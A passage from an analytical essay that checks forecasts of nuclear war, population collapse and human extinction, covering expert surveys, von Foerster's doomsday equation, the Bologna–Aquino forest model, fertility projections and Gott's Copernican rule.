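Historical near misses might narrow these ranges if researchers agreed on how close each one came to nuclear war. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, list 60 incidents and 14 ways a nuclear war could start, but decline to calculate a probability because it would involve too much guesswork. One of their examples is a Soviet submarine that American ships forced to the surface during the Cuban missile crisis. In some accounts, the captain ordered his crew to ready a nuclear torpedo, and a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused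 to allow its launch. In others, Arkhipov only helped to calm the captain down, and the submarine never came close to firing.

Vinton Cerf, one of the designers of the internet and Hellman's opponent in the 2021 debate, cites the same incident. He thinks such examples of sheer luck are enough to show that the risk is unacceptable, and that numbers add little because people can twist them to support any conclusion. But the two accounts of the submarine show that people can twist stories too.

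### Asking forecasters

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of nuclear experts on the risk of nuclear war, carried out for the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network. The survey covered 110 experts with at least five years of relevant experience, or two years and a relevant graduate degree, and 41 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. Each participant estimated the probability that by 2045 nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period. The median participant spent nine hours on two rounds of questions and wrote about 4,200 words of explanation. The researchers also gave a shorter version to 401 members of the public.

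The median expert gave 5%, the median superforecaster 1% and the median member of the public 10%. Spread evenly over the 21 years from 2024 to 2045, these are about 0.24%, 0.05% and 0.5% a year. Gross's 2% a year gives a 35% chance of war over the same period, which is seven times the median expert's figure and 35 times the median superforecaster's.

Gross did not say how many people a war must kill to count, and some nuclear wars would kill fewer than 10 million. That explains only a small part of the gap between his estimate and the experts', because his argument about lifespans depends on a war large enough to kill most of his audience. The experts also disagreed widely, and a quarter of them gave 18.5% or more, about 1% a year. The older figure that Gross quotes is therefore a respectable minority opinion among experts, while his doubled figure is further from most of their estimates.

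Earlier forecasts mostly lie between Gross's and those of the superforecasters. In a 1997 survey, eleven nuclear experts gave a median estimate of 29% for the chance that a nuclear weapon would be used in combat within fifty years. In a 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of the world's people by 2100. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the two groups debated such questions for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither changed the other's views very much.

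| Who | Event | Yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| Gross | Nuclear war | 2% |
| Hellman, 2021 | Full-scale nuclear war | 0.3% to 3% |
| Barrett and colleagues | American or Russian launch after a false alarm | 0.9% (median), 2% (mean) |
| Nuclear experts, 1997 | Any use of a nuclear weapon in combat | 0.7% |
| The public, in Williams and colleagues | More than 10 million deaths | 0.5% |
| Experts, in Williams and colleagues | More than 10 million deaths | 0.24% |
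| Tournament experts, 2022 | Deaths of at least a tenth of humanity | 0.11% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Deaths of at least a tenth of humanity | 0.05% |
| Superforecasters, in Williams and colleagues | More than 10 million deaths | 0.05% |

Superforecasters have earned some trust, but mostly on questions that resolve within about six months, and nobody has a track record of forecasting nuclear wars. Williams and colleagues also had few participants from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East, where some of the most likely wars would be fought.

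A typical answer can also hide wide disagreement among the individual answers. In 2024, Kwong and colleagues held three workshops in which 36 forecasters, nuclear specialists and other experts considered possible US conflicts with North Korea, Russia and China. Each scenario began in 2029 with a crisis that had killed 25 people. The participants estimated the chance that it would escalate through a series of thresholds: a hundred more deaths, a nuclear alert, a first nuclear detonation in the region, American nuclear use, and finally a nuclear attack on a US state.

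For one of the China scenarios, participants' estimates of the chance of reaching the last threshold, all-out war, differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If the crisis happened afresh every second, one participant's estimate implies that all-out war would typically follow after about eleven seconds, while another's implies a wait of more than 2,000 times the age of the universe. Kwong and colleagues say some of this spread is an artefact of tiny numbers, since two probabilities that both amount to "never" are not really different. Even so, they could not establish whether any one kind of crisis was more dangerous than another.

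In discussion, most participants stressed how uncertain escalation is. Yet on average they each assigned a probability of 70% to 75% to a single favourite route to all-out war, and the group had between five and eight different favourites for each scenario. Kwong and colleagues conclude that the main problem is how poorly anyone understands escalation, and that giving up on forecasts would only hide this. They want forecasters to give one significant figure, or just the nearest power of ten, and to state the uncertainty prominently. Rounded to the nearest power of ten, 1% and 2% are the same, and the estimates from Gross and the median expert differ by about a factor of ten.

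### Has the risk doubled?

Gross told Ghose that he went above 1% because of the lapsed treaties, the nine nuclear states, the war in Ukraine, the American bombing of Iran and a confrontation in which India and Pakistan almost went to war. Experts who gave high forecasts in the survey gave much the same reasons. Those who gave low forecasts said that nobody has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, that leaders want to avoid catastrophe even in wartime, and that safeguards against accidents have improved.

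The survey also allows a rough check on how much Gross's reasons should add. When the participants answered in 2024, they already knew about Ukraine and about all nine nuclear states. The bombing of Iran and the expiry of the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals came later. Williams and colleagues did ask how the forecasts would change if particular events happened by 2030, and the median expert gave these answers:

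| Event by 2030 | Chance of the event | Effect on the risk of catastrophe by 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Fighting between Russia and the United States that kills more than 500 | 5% | About 3 times higher |
| Chinese invasion of Taiwan | 25% | 2.3 times higher |
| Iran acquires nuclear weapons | 25% | 1.5 times higher |
| Fighting between India and Pakistan that kills more than 500 | 20% | 1.4 times higher |

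The experts agreed with Gross that wars and new nuclear states raise the risk, but their starting estimates were much lower than his. The worst of these events, Russian and American troops killing each other, would triple the median expert's estimate of the risk by 2045 from 5% to about 15%, or 0.8% a year. That is still below the 1% a year that Gross regards as out of date.

Forecasters were similarly restrained after Russia invaded Ukraine. One month into the war, 13 of the best forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus put the chance of a full-scale nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia before the end of that year at 0.35% (*Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, 2022). They considered this similar to the average yearly risk during the Cold War, and thought an accident or a false alarm was the most likely cause.

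Hellman was far more alarmed. In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2022), he wrote that the world had been playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years before the invasion and was now playing it once every year. With a six-chambered revolver, that is a rise from 1.1% a year to 17%, nearly fifty times the Metaculus figure for the same war. Four years without a nuclear war do not refute him, since his estimate gives that outcome a 48% chance. They are some evidence for the forecasters, whose estimate makes it about twice as likely.

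Gross hopes the world can lower the risk to 0.1% a year and recommends, among other things, that countries talk to each other. The median expert thought a secure communications network linking the leaders of all the nuclear states would cut the risk of a catastrophe by a quarter, but saw only a 15% chance of governments moving to set one up within about three years. Adopting all six of the general policies in the survey, including a treaty to stop producing material for bombs, would halve the risk, while Gross's goal would require cutting it by a factor of twenty, from his estimate of 2%.

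### What a nuclear war would leave

"Nuclear war" covers everything from a single explosion to the use of thousands of weapons. Participants in the Carnegie workshops generally expected the first detonation in a crisis to be a test or a demonstration, which might kill nobody. In about two-thirds of their forecasts, a nuclear war was most likely to stop after the adversary's first use, less likely to continue to American use, and least likely to become all-out. Hellman's figures also allow for limited wars, since they imply that only 10% to 50% of first uses would lead to a full-scale war.

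Hellman estimates that a full-scale nuclear war would probably kill more than a billion people. Many survivors of the explosions and radiation could then starve. Soot from burning cities would rise high into the atmosphere, where rain could not wash it out for years. It would block sunlight, cool the surface and ruin harvests, an effect climate scientists call nuclear winter. In a 2022 paper in Nature Food, Lili Xia and colleagues combined climate and crop models and estimated that more than two billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between the United States and Russia.

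Scientists disagree about how much soot a nuclear war would send high into the atmosphere. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fires from a nuclear war between India and Pakistan and found that too little soot would rise high enough to cause a nuclear winter. Other climate scientists replied that the simulation burned too little fuel. The death toll of a limited war depends heavily on who is right, and that depends on how cities burn, which nobody can test at full scale.

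Even the gloomier study, though, falls well short of predicting extinction, since five billion deaths would leave about three billion people alive. In the simulations of Xia and colleagues, Australia did much better than most countries, because its wheat suffered little from the cooling and it normally grows more food than it needs. New Zealand is also far from the likely targets, and the sea moderates its climate. Extinction would require something to kill the people in every such refuge as well. Barrett and colleagues allow that a large war might lead to the collapse of civilisation and even to extinction, and this route deserves the most worry. Survivors would have to farm without much of the trade, fuel, medicine and machinery they rely on now. But people lived in small farming communities for thousands of years without modern industry, and it would take more than its loss to kill everyone.

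People who have estimated the risk of extinction separately from the risk of war put it far lower. *Nuclear weapons*, by 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers that do good, gives a 20–50% chance of nuclear war in the next hundred years and about a 0.01% chance of a nuclear war that causes an existential catastrophe, a category that includes extinction. On those figures, between 1 in 5,000 and 1 in 2,000 nuclear wars would cause an existential catastrophe. Other estimates the organisation cites for the chance of such a catastrophe over the same period run from 0.005% to 1%, and Ord's is 0.1%.

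This step is as uncertain as the others. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk?* reports that the experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament disagreed more sharply about extinction by nuclear war than about shorter-term nuclear questions. But even the highest of these figures, 1%, is at most a twentieth of the chance of war that 80,000 Hours gives.

Gross's strongest statement leaves out this step. Scientific American's *Why game theory could be critical in a nuclear war* quotes him telling a physics conference in Erlangen in March that "the half-life of humanity is currently around 35 years", and explains this as a 50% chance that our species will be extinct by then. That would be true only if every nuclear war were certain to kill everyone. If the chance of nuclear war is 2% a year, as he estimates, and one nuclear war in twenty ends the species, which is the most pessimistic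 ratio above, the chance of extinction by nuclear war within 35 years is about 2.5%. If one nuclear war in 2,000 ends the species, the chance is about one in 4,000.

Gross's warning to individuals is better supported. His assumption that a nuclear war would kill someone born today is reasonable for the New York children he was discussing, if the war is a full-scale one. Worldwide, a full-scale war would kill about one person in eight by Hellman's figure of a billion deaths, and about three in five by the estimate of Xia and colleagues. A person's risk then depends mainly on the yearly chance of war. At Gross's rate, a twenty-year-old who hopes to live another fifty years has a 64% chance of seeing a nuclear war. If the rates in the survey stayed constant, the chance of seeing one that kills more than 10 million people would be 11% by the median expert's estimate and 2.4% by the median superforecaster's.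 Both are much lower than Gross's figure, but few people would willingly accept an 11% chance of such a war in their lifetime.

Gross's original claim, that people will probably not be around to see the forces of nature unified, could also come true without extinction. Physicists need universities, particle accelerators and several more generations of students. A world of three billion hungry survivors would have few of these for a long time, so a collapse could end the search for a unified theory or delay it for centuries. The relevant risk is a war large enough to bring down the main scientific countries. The closest forecasts are for a war that kills at least a tenth of humanity, and they range from 4% to 8% by 2100.

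## Extrapolating population and resources to a breaking point

Gross's 2% a year can be used to calculate the odds for any horizon, but not to predict when the end will come. Other physicists have tried to predict a date by fitting a curve to the past and extending it to the point where it becomes impossible or turns down. One such date, 13 November 2026, has already passed.

### An infinite population by 2026

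In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues at the University of Illinois, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published a paper in Science with that date in its title. They took 24 estimates of the world's population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and found a formula that matched them with a typical error of about 7%:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. As t approaches 2026.87, the bottom of the fraction shrinks to zero and the predicted population becomes infinite. DeGeurin (2026), in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, recalls their most famous line, that our great-great-grandchildren would not starve but would be "squeezed to death". The fit gave the year only to within about five and a half years either way. The exact day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday,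 as Yakovenko (2025) points out in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*.

The formula came from an argument about cooperation. If growth per head stays the same, a population doubles at regular intervals. Biologists usually expect growth per head to slow as animals crowd together and compete. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people can communicate and work together against nature, so a larger population should get better at staying alive, and growth per head should rise with numbers. In its simplest form, the argument gives

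dN/dt = N²/C, with the solution N = C/(D − t),

where C is a constant and D is the year of doom. Under this rule, each doubling takes half of the time that remains. Starting from 1960, the first takes about 33 years, the next 17 and the next 8, so an endless series of doublings fits into 67 years.

For decades, the world's population was larger than the formula predicted. In 1987, Stuart Umpleby published a paper about this in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".

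| Year | Formula | Actual population | Yearly growth the formula needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% |
| 1970 | 3.3 billion | 3.7 billion | 1.7% |
| 1987 | 4.7 billion | 5.0 billion | 2.5% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.8 billion | 14% |

The actual total fell behind the curve only in the mid-1990s, but growth had stopped following the formula well before that. World population growth peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s and has since slowed to about 0.9%. From the mid-1980s, keeping up with the formula would have required faster growth than humanity has ever had. By January 2026 it would have required more than 100% a year, or at least two births a year for every woman and girl on Earth. Researchers date the break differently because some look at growth and others at totals. Zaccone and Trachenko (2025), in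 *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by the most general dynamic model*, look at how growth responds to population size and put the change around 1970. Yakovenko plots the totals, which leave the curve after 2000.

### Why a good fit did not help

Von Foerster and his colleagues had a reasonable case for trusting their formula. They calculated that Charlemagne, using the population figures of his day, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They also noted that they were extending their data by only 4% in time. But over that 4% the curve rises from fewer than three billion people to infinitely many, so nearly all the population sizes it covers had never been observed.

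The date was also less certain than the fit suggested. Drozd-Rzoska, Sojecka and Rzoska (2025), in *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene*, explain that when all the observations lie far from a singularity, the point where a formula goes to infinity, the fitted values can have large errors even if the curve follows the data well. Yakovenko cites Johansen and Sornette, who tried singularities in 2030, 2040 and 2050 on population data up to 2000. All three gave decent fits with small changes to the exponent. The stated error of five and a half years therefore assumed that the formula was right and that growth would keep following it.

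That is what happened. Growth per head, which is the birth rate minus the death rate, had risen mainly because better food, sanitation and medicine were cutting deaths. But death rates can only fall so far, and couples later chose to have fewer children, so a larger population no longer meant faster growth.

TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* (1960) reported that von Foerster did not really believe in an infinite population. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, recalls discussing the 1960 paper with him and describes it as tongue-in-cheek. Von Foerster worked in cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves through feedback. According to Rocha, he wanted to show that it was hopeless to assume past patterns would continue, and to urge people to limit population growth before the planet's limits forced them to. The paper recommended cutting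 the average family to just over two children, which is roughly the world average now.

Physicists still extrapolate population curves, but the newer curves turn down instead of shooting up. Yakovenko, a physicist at the University of Maryland, replaces the singularity with a smooth peak of 8.23 billion in 2030, using a formula that physicists apply to quantities that approach zero without reaching it. The curve fits the data since 1700 well, but it is roughly symmetrical, so it falls as steeply as it rose, to 5.8 billion by 2062, a loss of 2.4 billion people in 32 years. Swanson and Tayman (2025), in *Human Extinction*, calculate that if all births had stopped after 2024, the world would lose about 3.5 billion people in 40 years. Yakovenko's decline would therefore require births to nearly stop or a catastrophe to kill enormous numbers of people, and the curve's fit to past data gives no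 reason to expect either.

Zaccone and Trachenko find a similar drop with a different method. They describe 12,000 years of population growth with one equation and find that the population could halve by 2064 if a war, an epidemic or a climate disaster suddenly made the Earth unable to support more than two billion people. They use the equation to calculate how fast the other six billion would disappear. The halving follows from the assumed limit of two billion, and they do not estimate how likely such a disaster is.

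### A race between technology and the forests

Bologna and Aquino add a mechanism. Their 2020 model, the source of the headlines about a 90% chance of collapse, treats people and forests as two quantities that affect each other:

dN/dt = r N (1 − N/(βR))

dR/dt = r′ R (1 − R/R₀) − a N R

N is the number of people and R is the area of forest. The population grows at a rate r of 1% a year when there is plenty of room. Each square kilometre of forest can support β people, so βR is a ceiling on the population. In the second equation, forest regrows at a rate r′ of about 0.1% a year towards its original area R₀ of 60 million square kilometres, and each person clears a fixed fraction a of the remaining forest a year. With a at one part in a trillion, six billion people clear 0.6% of the forest every year.

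The ceiling falls as the forest shrinks, while the population keeps rising until the two meet. Bologna and Aquino call this peak in population the "no-return point" because afterward the population can only fall with the ceiling. The date of the peak depends mostly on β. They prefer a value of 170, which they get by dividing an estimate of the most people the Earth can support, 10 billion, by the original forest area. With that value and a population of six billion in 2000, the peak comes after 22 years. If they instead fit β to recent population growth, they get at least 700, and the peak comes after 130 years.

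Technology offers the way out. Bologna and Aquino measure it by energy use, T, which grows in bursts:

dT/dt = α ξ(t) T

The rate α is 0.345 a year, which doubles T every two years. They take it from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about that often. The term ξ switches at random between 1, when technology grows, and 0, when it stands still. A run succeeds if T reaches the Sun's whole output, 4 × 10^26 watts, before the population peaks, and fails otherwise. Collecting that much power would require surrounding the Sun with a "Dyson sphere" of collectors. They simulated 10,000 runs for each setting and took the share that succeeded as the chance of avoiding collapse.

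Only technological progress is random in this model. The population and the forest follow fixed equations, so every run with the same settings has the same deadline. Technology has no effect on the forest until the civilisation reaches the target of capturing the Sun's output. A civilisation that has multiplied its energy use a trillion times and is a few doublings short of that target therefore collapses at the same time as one that has made no progress. Bologna and Aquino don't specify how capturing the Sun's output would save a population that has run out of trees.

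The result therefore depends heavily on what counts as success. They start T at 10^13 watts, roughly humanity's energy use, which makes the Sun's output about 45 doublings away. That is more than two billion times all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Easier targets would take much less time:

| Success means using | Doublings | Years, if use doubles every 2 years without pauses | Years, at 2% growth a year |
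|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times today's energy | 3.3 | 7 | 116 |
| As much as all the sunlight reaching the Earth | 14 | 28 | 490 |
| The Sun's whole output | 45 | 90 | 1,580 |

With β at 170 and a deadline of 22 years, the chance of reaching the Sun's output by doubling every two years is zero. Bologna and Aquino find that success is possible only if α is above 1.5, which means doubling in less than six months. With β at 700 and a deadline of 130 years, they get a chance of less than 10%. If the target were only all the sunlight reaching the Earth, almost every run with β at 700 would succeed.

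The result also depends on how long technological growth pauses. Bologna and Aquino calculate that energy use would take an average of 180 years to reach the Sun's output, with a formula that assumes technology stands still half the time. But they describe simulations in which growth lasts four years on average and pauses last one. With those durations, the average is about 113 years and most runs should reach that output before the 130-year deadline, which is hard to reconcile with a success rate below 10%.

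The headline figure of a 90% chance of collapse within a few decades also combines two settings of the model, and no single setting gives that result. The "less than 10%" chance of success is for β at 700, where the population does not peak for 130 years. The horizon of 20 to 40 years is for β at 170, where the chance of success at the Moore's law rate is zero.

### Checking the model against the world

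With the preferred β of 170, today's 40 million square kilometres of forest can support 6.8 billion people. Bologna and Aquino's paper puts the population at 7.5 billion, so by their equation it should already have been falling when they published. The calculation doesn't show this because it starts from six billion people in 2000. It puts the peak in 2022, at about 6.1 billion, but the real population is about 8.3 billion and still growing. That rules out this setting, the more alarming of the two, but not yet the milder one, which puts the peak around 2130.

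The model's deforestation rate is also too high. Bologna and Aquino took it from satellite data for 2000 to 2012, when the world lost 2.3 million square kilometres of tree cover. The same survey found 0.8 million square kilometres of new forest, which their rate leaves out. The 2025 assessment by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization puts the world's forests at about 41 million square kilometres, with a net loss of about 41,000 a year over the past decade, or 0.1%. In the 1990s, the net loss was more than twice as large. With today's population, the model's equations give a loss of about 0.8% a year, eight times the measured rate. At the measured rate, the forests would last about a thousand years, rather than the 100 to 200 that Bologna and Aquino expected. The net figure somewhat understates the damage, because it lets a new plantation make up for the loss of an ancient forest. But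 if the forest shrinks by 0.1% a year, the peak for β at 170 moves from 22 years after 2000 to about 80.

The assumption about energy use errs in the other direction, because it applies Moore's law, which describes chips. The world's energy use has lately grown by 1% to 2% in most years, which doubles it in 35 to 70 years instead of two. At 2% a year, reaching the Sun's output takes nearly 1,600 years, far beyond either deadline. Correcting this assumption would lower the chance of success from "less than 10%" to zero for every value of β considered, even though the world would be no more dangerous than before, because the estimate depends on how close humanity is to building a Dyson sphere.

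In the equations, the population falls slowly after the peak, because r and the shrinking forest limit how fast it can decline. With Bologna and Aquino's own values, it drops by about 6% in the first fifty years if β is 170, and by about 11% if β is 700. They call this a collapse, and describe it as rapid and disastrous, because they think an orderly decline is unrealistic in a badly damaged environment. They may be right, since hungry countries fight and trade breaks down, but this judgement doesn't come from the equations.

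The two equations come from a 2008 model of Easter Island, or Rapa Nui, by Bologna and a colleague. In the traditional story, the islanders cut down their palm forest, and then a crash in the 1600s killed most of them. Bologna and Aquino think our situation is similar, because we can't leave our planet either. But in a 2024 paper in Nature, Víctor Moreno-Mayar and colleagues analysed the genomes of 15 islanders who lived between about 1670 and 1950. A severe crash leaves a mark in the DNA of later generations, because the survivors carry only part of the earlier genetic variety. The team found no such mark. The population seems to have grown slowly until the 1860s, when slave raiders from Peru took many of the islanders and disease killed many more.

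A mild decline might not show up in fifteen genomes, but they are good evidence against a collapse. The island lost nearly all of its trees, which in the model cuts the population it can support to almost nothing. Yet the islanders kept farming and their numbers kept growing. The island inspired the model, but its history is evidence against the model's central premise that the number of people a place can support is proportional to its forest.

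### Falling births, carried forward to zero

Population could peak because people are having fewer children, a cause these equations leave out. Replacement fertility is the number of births per woman that keeps a population steady in the long run, about 2.1 in countries with low mortality and slightly more for the world as a whole. IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate* (2026) quotes a new analysis by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick as saying that humanity is "likely below replacement fertility" for the first time. According to a Chinese news report, 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026), they expect the population to peak at 9 billion in 2056. The UN's 2024 projection puts the peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. In Bologna and Aquino's simulations, either peak would count as the start of a collapse,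 even if its only cause were couples wanting smaller families.

The demographers Swanson and Tayman project the fall in births forward until humanity is extinct. They use the child-adult ratio, the number of children under five divided by the number of people aged 15 to 44, which fell 7.5%, from 0.197 in 2019 to 0.183 in 2024. They assume that it keeps falling by 7.5% every five years indefinitely and that death rates at each age stay at current levels. They then move each age group forward five years at a time, removing those who die and adding the new children.

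| Year | World population |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 8.06 billion |
| 2074 | 7.57 billion |
| 2124 | 2.77 billion |
| 2174 | 363 million |
| 2224 | 17 million |
| 2274 | 273,000 |
| 2324 | 1,694 |
| 2394 | 0 |

Using UN data instead moves the projected extinction date to about 2430. Swanson and Tayman think extinction could come a few decades sooner, because the last generations would grow old with nobody to look after them. If all births had stopped in 2024, the last people would die by 2134.

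Ageing a population forward is a standard and sound method, and it makes the first few decades of the projection fairly reliable. The rest depends on the 7.5% decline. That trend is based on two observations five years apart, a period that included a pandemic, whereas von Foerster had 24 observations over nearly two thousand years. If births per woman fall at the same rate as the ratio, the average would drop below South Korea's present level, the lowest of any large country, by about the end of this century. It would be about half a child per woman by 2124 and about a tenth by 2224, both far below what any country has recorded.

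Swanson and Tayman are right that a population with fertility permanently below replacement eventually dies out, but the date depends on whether fertility keeps falling or settles. The UN projects 1.84 births per woman in 2100. If fertility stayed there, each generation would be about 12% smaller than the last. The population would take about 170 generations, or some 5,000 years, to fall from ten billion people to one, more than ten times as long as Swanson and Tayman project.

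A world average also hides differences between groups. Some religious communities have far more children than their neighbours. If a community of one million people kept having three children per woman, it would number about 80 million by 2394, when the projection reaches zero, though its descendants might not keep its customs. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that fertility is still trending down in 219 countries and territories, rich and poor, and that none shows a clear sign of levelling off. That is a good reason to expect a smaller population in the next century, perhaps much smaller. Extinction would require the decline to continue for centuries in every community on Earth, even as the population shrank and land and housing became almost free.

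Swanson and Tayman call their projection deterministic, meaning that it makes no allowance for uncertainty. Like von Foerster's, it gives a date but no survival probability. Turning either date into a probability would require an estimate of how likely the trend is to continue, and a record of the trend can't provide one.

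## Gott's rule: being at an ordinary moment

Gott's rule uses only a thing's present age to give the probability that it will end by any given date, whereas a fitted curve gives a date without a probability. Gott thought of the rule in the summer of 1969, when he visited the Berlin Wall as a tourist. The Wall was eight years old, and he had no reason to think that his visit fell at any special point in its history, so he gave himself a 50% chance of being there during the middle half of its life. If he was there at the start of that middle half, a quarter of the Wall's life had passed and three quarters, or 24 years, remained. If he was there at the end, only a quarter remained, or two years and eight months. He told a friend that the Wall had a 50% chance of lasting for a time between those limits. It came down twenty years later, and in 1993 he published the general argument in Nature.

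### From an ordinary moment to a probability

The argument has three premises:

- The thing has a beginning and an end, and you can observe it only in between.
- Nothing is special about the moment at which you observe it. Gott calls this the Copernican principle, after the astronomer who moved the Earth from the centre of the universe.
- If your moment is not special, it is equally likely to fall anywhere between the beginning and the end.

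Let r be the fraction of the thing's life that has already passed, so that r = past / (past + future). By the third premise, every value of r between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and the chance that r is at most 1/4, for example, is 1/4. The future is at least Y times as long as the past exactly when r is at most 1/(1 + Y). Therefore

P(future ≥ Y × past) = 1/(1 + Y).

When Y is 1, the thing has even odds of lasting as long again as it already has. When Y is 9, the chance is one in ten. To get a 95% interval, Gott cuts 2.5%, or one fortieth, from each end of the thing's life. The future is 39 times as long as the past if one fortieth of that life has passed, and 1/39 as long if one fortieth remains. Our species is about 200,000 years old, and dividing and multiplying that by 39 gives the limits of his forecast, 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. The same rule gives us even odds of surviving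 another 200,000 years and a one in six chance of surviving another million.

Gott reached a bleaker conclusion about colonising the stars by counting people instead of years. He reckons that colonising the whole Galaxy would multiply the human population about a billionfold. Everyone alive today would then be among roughly the first billionth of all humans, and by his rule the chance of that is about one in a billion. His Nature paper also gives a reason, which Corliss (1993) quotes in *Already, Now, We Are Forgotten on Those Stellar Shores*: "living things do not usually live up to their maximum potential."

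Gott is more hopeful about a single colony. In *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program* (2007), he borrows a puzzle from the statistician Harold Jeffreys, in which a traveller arrives in an unknown town, sees a tram numbered 100, and has to guess how many trams there are. The rule gives even odds that there are at least 200. Everyone so far has been born on planet number 1, so the rule also gives even odds that people will one day be born on at least two planets. But human spaceflight was 45 years old when Gott wrote, so the rule gave it even odds of ending within another 45 years. He therefore wants a self-supporting colony on Mars before about 2051.

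### Forty-four shows and 313 leaders

On 27 May 1993, the day his Nature paper came out, Gott tested the rule by looking up the 44 plays and musicals then running on and off Broadway and telephoning each theatre to ask when its show had opened. By 2007, 40 had closed, all within the 95% limits. *Marisol* had run for 7 days and ran for 10 more. *Cats* had run for 3,885 days and lasted another 2,663. *Kiss of the Spider Woman*, then 24 days old, came fairly close to exceeding the upper limit by running for another 765 days, nearly 32 times its age. Gott also listed the 313 heads of state and government in office that day. By July 2003, one was still in office, and the rule's predictions had been right for 295 of the others and wrong for 17, a success rate of 94.55%.

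But the upper limit is 1,521 times the lower one, and for *Cats* the limits were 100 days and 415 years. Caves objects that anyone could have the same success with an interval that wide. He thinks a better test is the high probability the rule gives to very long futures. At the end of November 1999, *Cats* had run for 6,263 days, and the rule gave it a one in five chance of running for at least another 68 years. The show closed less than ten months later.

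Baseball is a similar case. In 1996, Gott told the science writer James Glanz that there was a 95% chance that the Chicago White Sox, who had last won the World Series in 1917, would not win it in the next two years but would do so before the year 5077. *Point, Counterpoint and the Duration of Everything* (Glanz, 2000) calls this a very wide range. The team won in 2005, and Gott counts the prediction as a success. But his rule had given only a 10% chance of a win by that year. Caves calculated that the chance would be 26% if all thirty clubs were equally likely to win each season. In 2008, Caves applied the rule to the Chicago Cubs, who had gone 99 years without a title, and got even odds that they would go at least another 99, but they won in 2016.

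A high success rate in these tests is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Gott chose his samples without regard to age. If you pick a date at random and list everything in progress, whether plays, dogs or thunderstorms, about 95% of the items will be in the middle 95% of their lives. As with the urns, that doesn't give each item a 95% chance of ending within the limits set by its own age. Gott reports that the rule works for 96% of all the people who were alive in 1993, but less well for the very young and the very old. Caves illustrates the error with a spectator at a baseball game who announces, to no one's surprise, that half the crowd are in the first half of their lives, and then tells a sixty-year-old in the next seat that he has a 50% chance of living to 120.

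### What knowing the age changes

Caves worked out where the step from the crowd to the sixty-year-old goes wrong. He starts with a prior for how long things of this kind last, in which w(T) is the probability of a total duration T, and then updates it on one piece of information at a time.

1. You don't know when the thing began. To respect the Copernican principle, you treat every starting date as equally likely, whatever the duration.
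2. You find the thing in progress. Something that lasts a hundred years is ten times as likely to be in progress on a random date as something that lasts ten, so this discovery multiplies the probability of each duration by T. You now have T × w(T).
3. You don't yet know its age, so for any given T you treat every age from 0 to T as equally likely. Among things of the same duration, a share of 1/(1 + Y) therefore have a future at least Y times as long as their past. This holds for every duration, so it holds for the whole collection, whatever the prior.
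4. You learn the age, t. This rules out every duration shorter than t. For each longer one, the probability of finding it at just this age is proportional to 1/T, so you multiply T × w(T) by 1/T. The two factors cancel and leave w(T).

Step 3 is Gott's rule, and Caves accepts it. But at that point nobody knows the age, so the rule can't forecast anything. After step 4, you have the prior you started with, minus the durations that the thing has already outlived. If Π(t) is the prior probability of lasting at least t years, then

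P(future ≥ Y × t, given age t) = Π((1 + Y)t) / Π(t).

This equals 1/(1 + Y) for every age only if Π(t) is proportional to 1/t, which requires a prior w(T) proportional to 1/T².

One of Caves's examples is a timer that releases poison gas exactly 30 minutes after it starts. A prisoner who wakes to its ticking and can't see the dial is right to use Gott's rule and give even odds that at least half the time is left. If the dial shows 20 minutes have gone, the rule gives a two in three chance of more than ten minutes to live, but the prisoner has exactly ten.

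Gott's rule is also the forecast of someone who believes the risk is constant but has no idea how large it is. If the hazard rate is constant and every possible rate, from zero upwards, is equally probable, averaging over the rates gives exactly the 1/T² prior for the total duration. Laplace's rule of succession starts from nearly the same assumption, and for nuclear weapons the two rules give almost the same risk for the coming year, about 1.2%.

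Small changes to the prior alter the forecast a good deal. For something 81 years old, such as nuclear weapons, Gott's rule gives a 29% chance of lasting 200 more years. If Π(t) falls with the square root of t instead, the chance is 54%, and if it falls with the square of t, the chance is 8%. All three priors are equally vague about time scales. Crooked Timber's *Towards a survival analysis for the Copernicans* (2007) argues more generally that with a single observation, the arbitrary choice of distribution determines the confidence interval.

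Knowing more about the thing reduces this freedom. Caves used the example of the journal Nature, which was 123 years old in 1993. Gott's rule gives it even odds of lasting another 123 years. If an established journal faces a constant hazard rate with a mean lifetime of 60 years, roughly a human lifetime, the chance is 13%. In a compromise model where a long record of success lowers the risk but the 60 years still matter, it is 31%. Caves doesn't insist on either figure, but he argues that journals, governments and plays all have time scales that a forecaster should use, such as the length of a career or the time it takes for fashions to change.

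### Six old dogs

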